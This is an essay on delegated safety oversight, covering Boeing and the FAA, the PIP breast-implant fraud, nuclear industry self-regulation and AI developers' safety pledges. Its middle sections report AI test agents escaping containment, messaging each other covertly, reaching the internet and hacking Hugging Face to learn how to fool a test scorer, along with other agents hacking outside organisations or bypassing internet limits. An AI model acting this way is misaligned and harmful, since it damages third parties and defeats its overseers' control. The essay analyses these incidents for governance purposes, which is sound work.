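On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. According to CBS News, eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries.

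Four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to make repairs and never put them back. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of the technicians who specialised in this job were at work when somebody closed the plug. Nobody had recorded the work properly, so no quality inspector checked it.

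The accident is weaker evidence against delegation than it first appears, because the FAA, not a Boeing delegate, had certified the Alaska aircraft. The FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAXs in 2019. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. But an inspector at the end of the production line can't see missing bolts behind a cabin wall, and there was no paperwork that would have given the inspector a reason to look for them.

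The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Its report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, also lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. The FAA had taken over final sign-off from Boeing, but this had not helped it see what was happening in the factory.

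### Are the delegates safe from pressure?

Seven weeks after the blowout, a panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act reported on Boeing's safety culture, having read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* sets out the panel's findings. In 2021 Boeing had moved the administration of its delegates out of the units that design and sell aircraft, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a delegate through pay or furlough rankings.

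Boeing's bonuses gave managers little reason to side with a delegate who caused a delay. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 percent of the annual bonus award for 2022. It also found that Boeing's more than 1,000 delegates were becoming less experienced as a group because many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

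The FAA later found the kind of pressure the Act was meant to prevent. Between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX that the delegate had already decided didn't meet the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for this and for hundreds of quality violations at two factories.

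Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, told Reuters that the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He is right that the amount was small for Boeing. An airliner sells for tens of millions of dollars, so the fine for all these violations was a small fraction of the price of the one aircraft the employee wanted to deliver.

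A limit on production can cost a company much more than a fine. According to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month from the blowout until October 2025. If that limit delayed even one $50 million aircraft a month, it delayed monthly revenue of about 16 times the $3.1 million fine. But Boeing had trouble reaching 38 for much of that time, so the limit cost it less than it might have.

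### Taking back the certificates, and returning them

In 2022, the FAA also took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 because of production defects. In both cases, Boeing lost authority over only this final step, and its delegates went on approving designs and test results.

In August 2023, five months before the blowout, FAA officials tried to return the power too early. View from the Wing reports that the transportation department's inspector general later found no objective criteria behind the attempt. Inspectors had been finding more problems on the 737, and the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these processes were not effective.

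The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weekly. The FAA (2026) announced in July that the two had produced comparable findings over eight months, and it restored Boeing's full power to issue certificates from 20 July. The FAA continues to inspect and audit the factories.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same production lines. If Boeing's inspectors had been letting faults through, they should have recorded fewer than the FAA's did. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and the announcement gave no figures.

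The test is also poor at detecting rare faults. Suppose each side certified 180 aircraft, and one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous defect like the missing bolts. There would be a 49 percent chance that none of the 360 aircraft had the defect, in which case both sides' records would look equally good, no matter how careless one of them was.

The FAA approved two more versions of the MAX in 2026, the MAX 7 in August after almost a decade of review and the MAX 10 on 20 October. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act, with an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor. However, the Act originally barred the FAA from certifying, after December 2022, any airliner that lacked a modern system for ranking warnings to the crew. Neither version had one, so Congress exempted both and required other improvements.

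The long delays suggest that the FAA no longer rushes to meet Boeing's schedule. In September 2026 it paused work on the MAX 10 over a software fault, then decided that the fault wasn't a safety concern and that Boeing could fix it later. Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait* mentions reports that some airlines would refuse aircraft with the affected software. Boeing had hidden MCAS from its customers before the crashes, so it is an improvement if airlines now know about a fault and can object to it.

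In late November 2026, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026). Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that the inspector general had also opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

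The FAA's staff shortage extends beyond its oversight of Boeing. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* (2026) reports that too few inspectors and poor access to safety data had limited the agency's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines.

### Why airlines share their mistakes

Aviation companies also cooperate on safety through industry consortia, which have a much better reputation. Simpson and colleagues say these consortia played a key part in making flying safer.

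The best-known example is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the FAA works with airlines, manufacturers and unions. It began in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The team studied past accidents, ranked possible remedies by how much risk they would remove, and asked its members to adopt the best ones voluntarily. By its own estimate, the risk of death on American airline flights fell by 83 percent by 2008. Some of that drop came from mandatory measures, such as the FAA's requirement that airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

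In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, removed the names and published the lessons. Pilots who report an honest mistake within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty for it. NASA runs the system because pilots would be less willing to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

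A pilot who files such a report protects himself and does his airline almost no harm, whereas a delegate who refuses to approve an aircraft protects passengers he doesn't know, makes his employer miss a delivery that week, and may do worse in his next salary review.

Reporting also works even when most people don't report. If 50 crews run into the same confusing chart and each has only a 10 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one will. But a design may have only one delegate reviewing it. If that delegate has a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure, a fault could have the same chance of getting through.

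But reports come from events that have already happened, so they can't replace certification of a new design. They can improve certification if factory workers and engineers file them too. The expert panel found that Boeing had a confidential reporting programme with the FAA and the machinists' union in Washington state, but not at every other site, and recommended extending it to all of them.

### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

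The European Union relies on private companies, called notified bodies, to certify most higher-risk medical devices. National governments authorise these companies, but each manufacturer picks one and pays it. Unlike Boeing's delegates, the certifiers aren't employees of the manufacturer.

That independence didn't protect women who received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From about 2001, PIP filled most of its silicone implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Perhaps 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced its visits in advance, never examined the implants, and never checked the business records that could have shown what PIP was buying. French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010,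 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud. The fraud lasted for years because TÜV Rheinland checked documents and procedures that PIP had prepared for it. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

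Rules in force since 2021 require a surprise visit with product tests at least once every five years. If a notified body does the minimum and picks the date at random, a manufacturer that cheats for two years has a 40 percent chance of facing one in that time.

### What the regulator has to keep

A regulator that delegates needs enough expertise of its own to disagree with its delegates, and spot checks can't replace that expertise. Suppose delegates make 10,000 findings on a new aircraft, 20 of them wrong, and the regulator's engineers have time to redo 200. If they choose at random, they have only about a one-in-three chance of picking any of the 20. To do better, they have to know which parts of the design are new or dangerous, and they can't rely solely on the company to tell them, because it has a reason to understate the novelty and the danger.

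Engineers also lose this judgment if they never certify anything themselves. Before the crashes, the FAA planned to cut direct involvement in projects from about 40 percent of its certification resources to 15 percent. Three unions that represented its certification staff, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, objected in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019). They had jobs to protect, but the MAX bore out their concern. The FAA would do better to keep some findings in every technical field for its own engineers, even where a delegate could make them more cheaply.

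A design change has to trigger a new review. TÜV Rheinland had approved implants with a different gel from the one PIP used, and the FAA's engineers had reviewed a weaker MCAS than the one Boeing installed. In both cases the company knew about the change but the certifier didn't. The 2020 Act requires a comprehensive safety analysis of design changes, but this still relies on the company to report them truthfully. The regulator therefore also needs to test finished products and look at records that weren't written for it.

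Delegates have to be able to report a problem without risking their careers. A ban on pressuring them is hard to enforce when a manager can give a delegate a small raise and cite some other reason. The FAA could require Boeing to get its consent before cutting a delegate's pay, ranking a delegate for furlough or moving a delegate to another job. Delegates would then no longer depend on the people whose work they can block, though Boeing would lose some control over its staff and might find it harder to remove a poor engineer.

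Finally, the regulator must be able to take delegated power back, and must sometimes do so. The FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX for more than six years, partly because its own inspectors could do the work. But it couldn't take over the design approvals of more than 1,000 delegates without halting Boeing's new projects, and Boeing knows this. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority for another three years. Unless the FAA hires many more engineers before that authority expires in 2028, a threat to withdraw the rest of Boeing's delegated powers will not be very believable.

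## Which AI harms would AI developers share

Airbus's shares rose when Boeing had accidents in 2024, whereas the Three Mile Island accident hurt every nuclear operator in the United States. Whether AI developers have reason to police each other depends on whether their industry is more like aircraft manufacturing or nuclear power.

In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor argues that AI developers should copy the nuclear operators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation and could, in the extreme, make the industry collapse. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, wants the law to make developers buy insurance. Simpson and colleagues rely less on the nuclear case, drawing four lessons from it and four from aviation. They use these lessons to advise groups such as the Frontier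 Model Forum, which leading developers founded.

The argument depends on four claims: a disaster at one developer would damage the others, the developers expect this, they can see and punish each other's carelessness, and restraint costs them less than the losses it prevents.

Much of the research comparing AI with nuclear technology is about bombs rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has many uses, it is hard to detect, private organisations develop it, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where it fails, by showing that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

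Most of these objections matter more for an arms treaty than for an AI version of INPO, because INPO also dealt with private companies. But the first objection is serious for both. A reactor produces electricity and has one kind of accident that everybody fears, whereas an AI model can do harm in many unrelated ways, and developers may share the losses from only some of them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

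In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on their own. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started two months earlier, when an agent in training left a message for other agents in a shared software system on 12 May. Agents reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. OpenAI's accompanying technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the shared system on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

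The next day, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about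 how the scorer worked. OpenAI says the attack didn't improve their scores, because its scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

Other developers then reported their own incidents. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, beginning in April. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the outside firm running the test.

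### Did one company's incident cost the others?

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry and that the Hugging Face attack had made it more urgent. One would expect this if an accident at one developer also harms the others. METR will also receive a demand for information, according to Mint.

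This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta also had incidents, so the FTC might have investigated them even if OpenAI's agents had never escaped. An investigation also isn't a penalty, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) points out that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

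The leading developers' revenue kept rising, so customers don't seem to have punished the industry much, but developers could still have lost some sales. If a developer's sales would have grown by 10 percent in a month and the news reduced them by 2 percent, they would still have risen by about 8 percent. Barnett and King could measure such losses in the chemical industry through share prices, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange in July 2026.

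The incidents may have been too small. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that American support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, though some of that fall may have come before the accident. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Nothing similar has happened to AI. Victor himself thinks probably none of the incidents so far is enough to inspire a serious system of self-regulation.

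A bigger accident might not produce the same reaction against AI, because governments want the technology more than they wanted nuclear power. Trout suggests that a government may rescue AI companies after a disaster if it considers them critical to the economy or national security, and notes that a likelier rescue makes a regulatory backlash less likely. In September, President Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI", but added that law enforcement would rein things in if necessary. Developers who expect that kind of support have less to fear from a rival's accident than nuclear operators had.

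### Do developers expect a shared loss?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, takes such statements as a sign that AI companies see themselves as "hostages of one another". He proposes in Live Science that the companies evaluate each other's models before release.

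However, Bhardwaj's explanation mixes two situations with different effects. A company that fears a rival's accident will ruin its own business wants the rival to be careful, but if it feels compelled to keep up with a reckless rival, as he also suggests, it may become reckless itself. He adds that society bears the downside of this rivalry while the companies keep the gains. To the extent that this is true, the companies have little reason to police each other.

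Some calls for restraint may also be commercially motivated. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies began asking for a slower pace at a suspicious time, just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks the companies also worry about safety. A company with both motives might sincerely join a safety agreement but still push for rules that hurt its competitors most.

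The history of nuclear power gives another reason for doubt. Trout describes how Congress in 1975 required all reactor operators to help pay for any accident whose costs exceeded the first layer of insurance. Each operator had a direct financial stake in the others' safety, but they didn't create INPO until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If AI developers are like nuclear operators, they may understand that they share the risk and still not organize to regulate themselves until after a disaster.

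They also have to recognise a danger when they see one. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for its response to the July outage weren't aware of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating with each other. Boeing's leaders had a similar problem with MCAS.

### Seeing and punishing a rival's carelessness

The AI industry should be easier to police because it is concentrated in a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, which need huge, visible data centres. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies each. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods under a major export-control agreement has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

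But a data centre only shows a rival how much computing power a developer has. To find out whether anybody investigated the alert on 27 June, the rival would need to read internal records and talk to staff, as INPO's inspectors do.

METR's investigation shows how much access an outsider can get now. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR says OpenAI answered its questions openly and shared more data when asked. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigation's scope. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced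 some of its edits, but it stands by its conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outsiders to trace such behaviour back to the training that caused it. Those outsiders would see some of a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI let METR in, but it would have much more to lose by letting in engineers from Google. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation between rival countries, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Victor expects few AI companies to lend their key employees to an inspection body, so he suggests hiring engineers who care about the problem and paying them well.

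A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep each other's failures quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. A body run by AI developers would face the same temptation after an accident. AI developers' record in 2026 is somewhat better. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, since Hugging Face had already disclosed it, but Anthropic searched its own records for failures and published what it found.

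Punishing AI developers is even harder. INPO is supported by the nuclear industry's insurer, which can threaten to withdraw coverage, but Trout thinks existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude many of the worst AI disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer can't use this threat against an AI developer that doesn't have the coverage.

Some developers may also never join an industry body. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anybody can use the models and remove their safeguards. Many of these developers are Chinese, and an American body would have no power over them. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Several nuclear startups were also balking at joining INPO in April 2026, according to E&E News.

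### What restraint costs in a race

Competition rewards some kinds of safety. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a developer that fixes this will win business. Trout argues that preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, and that startups under pressure to grow will put off this work. In a survey he cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should get more or much more priority. Many researchers would probably like more research funding anyway, but Trout's explanation fits how the market works.

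Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a disaster at any AI company would halve its value. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point is then worth $2.5 billion a year to this developer alone. That would pay for a great deal of testing and security. But suppose the precaution is a six-month delay that makes the developer lose its lead and therefore a fifth of its value. The delay costs $100 billion, so it would have to cut the chance of disaster by 40 percentage points for the developer to break even.

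If all the leading developers delay together, none falls behind the others, so each loses much less by waiting. How long they can wait then depends on developers outside the group. With these outsiders four months behind, a one-month delay uses up a quarter of the lead, and a six-month delay puts the outsiders in front. The outsiders might slow down too if they rely on copying the leaders. Even so, a few American companies are much more likely to keep an agreement on better testing and short delays than one on a long halt.

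Even developers with the best intentions would need to coordinate. When many people can each take a risky step on their own, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Trout applies this idea, called the unilateralist's curse, to AI developers. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will release such a model. With ten developers, the chance is 40 percent. They could lower it by showing each other their test results before a release.

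Basic safety research is easier to share. If a new technique costs $100 million to develop and is worth $40 million to each of five companies, none of them will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $200 million to the group. However, in a model Hatz describes, safety investments can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A joint research programme would therefore work better alongside an agreement about when to release models.

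### Bankruptcy, and disasters too large to punish

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that in 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors gave them more money.

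He was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy probably isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for the market seems to matter more to them.

That is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but Trout chose that figure because insurers could pay it, not because it is the most damage AI could do. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay. For harm of that size, bankruptcy would again remove most of the incentive that lawsuits provide.

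Some AI researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can't deter a company from causing that, because they come after the harm, when nobody would be left to sue, issue fines or stop buying. Developers would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful. But an executive who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway, and less safely, may decide that the safest option is to build it first. As Trout notes, the industry's leaders describe the stakes in existential terms, and this belief can lead them to race as well as to be cautious.

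Rules for such risks therefore have to penalise carelessness before it leads to a disaster. The Hugging Face attack was a chance to do that, since it revealed a serious failure while doing fairly little harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Nuclear power or social media?

The table sorts five harms by who would bear the loss. The last column is a judgement about incentives, not about how likely or serious each harm is.

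| Harm | Who bears most of the loss | What other developers lose | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible catastrophe, such as AI agents shutting down a power grid | People outside the industry | Public trust, and perhaps the freedom to operate | Nuclear power |
| Criminal misuse | The victims | A lot after a spectacular attack, but little after ordinary fraud | Nuclear power for spectacular attacks, social media for fraud |
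| Harm to young chatbot users | Children and their families | Little, unless courts or legislators act | Social media |
| Job loss | Workers who lose pay | Little, since replacing workers brings in revenue | Social media |
| Slow damage to public debate | Voters and readers | Almost nothing | Social media |

If an AI model caused a power failure that killed people, it would frighten customers and legislators no matter which company had developed the model. Victor and Trout have this case in mind, and the nuclear comparison fits it best, although people outside the industry would still bear most of the loss.

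Criminal misuse is harder to classify. If someone used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, every developer would quickly face questions. But pensioners defrauded by a scammer using a chatbot probably won't know that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Open-weight models complicate both cases because criminals can switch to one with its safeguards removed, and companies that kept their safeguards may still share the blame.

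Harm to young users is much more like the harm from Instagram. A company may profit from a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking, and the harm is spread across many families. Trout mentions a growing number of cases in which chatbots slowly reinforced their users' delusions. Families can at least identify the company and sue it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm their products cause, and the cases against Meta show how expensive such liability can become. If courts agree, harm to children could become a loss that the whole industry has reason to prevent.

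Lawsuits are much less likely to have that effect on job loss. An employer who replaces ten clerks with AI is satisfied with the product, and the clerks have no claim against the developer. No developer would expel a rival from an industry body for selling a product that works. Job loss also isn't pure damage in the way a blackout is, because the clerks' loss may be partly a gain for people who now pay lower prices.

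Damage to public debate may be the hardest of the five to deal with. If AI-written articles and comments gradually made people less able to tell what is true, nobody could say which model was responsible or how much of the change was due to AI. The public would not turn against the industry all at once. Developers would keep selling the tools, and a self-regulatory body they ran would have no financial reason to stop them.

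## What AI developers have promised and kept

AI developers began making joint safety promises in July 2023, three years before the Hugging Face attack. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers, share what they learned about risks, guard the models against theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-made content, public reporting, research on harm to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

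The first version of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best already on the market, so a company whose new model matched GPT-4 without surpassing it had promised nothing about that model. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the promises to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 companies whether they still stood by their promises. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

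At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a stronger promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories. Each agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't do so. Eight of the twenty hadn't published a framework by late 2025.

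### Three scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for the 16 companies that made them, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. Scores ranged from 4 of the 30 points for Apple to 25 for OpenAI.

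Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three requirements. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 percent.

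A company that scored zero may still have protected its models from theft. It has its own reasons to guard its most valuable files, and publishing details of its security could help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own.

Other scores were too generous. Half the companies made no AI pictures or sound, so they automatically passed the questions about labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its apps prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A New Mexico jury later judged Meta's record much more harshly.

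Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies, but the leading developers might have tested their models and published safety reports without promising to.

The Seoul frameworks came out much worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

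The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and they ranked that framework third. They also scored what companies wrote, and what the companies do may be better or worse. xAI had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. Its draft framework had set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

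In many frameworks, the company says it "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that the company broke its word. This wording matters more now that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Such fines, like the New Mexico order against Meta, may lead companies to promise less.

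The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent comparison, based on evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. They relied mostly on public information and couldn't verify the companies' claims.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer that ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to pay more attention to the specific findings than to the grades.

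| Company | White House promises met by the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Score for written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
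| xAI | Didn't sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Didn't sign | No framework | F |

The leading developers did most of what they promised in 2023, partly because the promises were vague and easy to keep. Their frameworks did much worse when researchers compared them with what other dangerous industries have to do.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most demanding promise was Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

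The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company may protect nobody. Suppose Anthropic stops for six months because it can't make a model safe, and a less careful rival is two months behind. The public gains only two months before the rival builds a similar model and takes the lead. If Anthropic were a year ahead, it could pause for the full six months and keep its lead.

Critics reply that the exception applies when a pause is needed most. If all the leading developers are within two months of each other, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous their models are. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The Seoul promise, which all four companies had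 signed, made no exception for a company with close rivals.

Anthropic has the better argument about what one company's pause can achieve, but the critics are right about what happens when every company makes the same exception. A conditional promise can still work if each company agrees to stop when the others do and outsiders can check that they have stopped. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. They didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

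The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy by itself. The new version has some outside checks, including reviews of the company's risk reports. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, reports that the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber tests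 and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Both companies probably gave up a good deal by pausing. If the best open-weight models were about four months behind, two weeks used up roughly an eighth of the lead. But both companies acted only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

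OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume the large run. On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The agent may not have come from the large run, but OpenAI's controls were evidently still incomplete when it restarted that run.

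In September, after a much smaller incident than the July attack, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which again left the decision to OpenAI.

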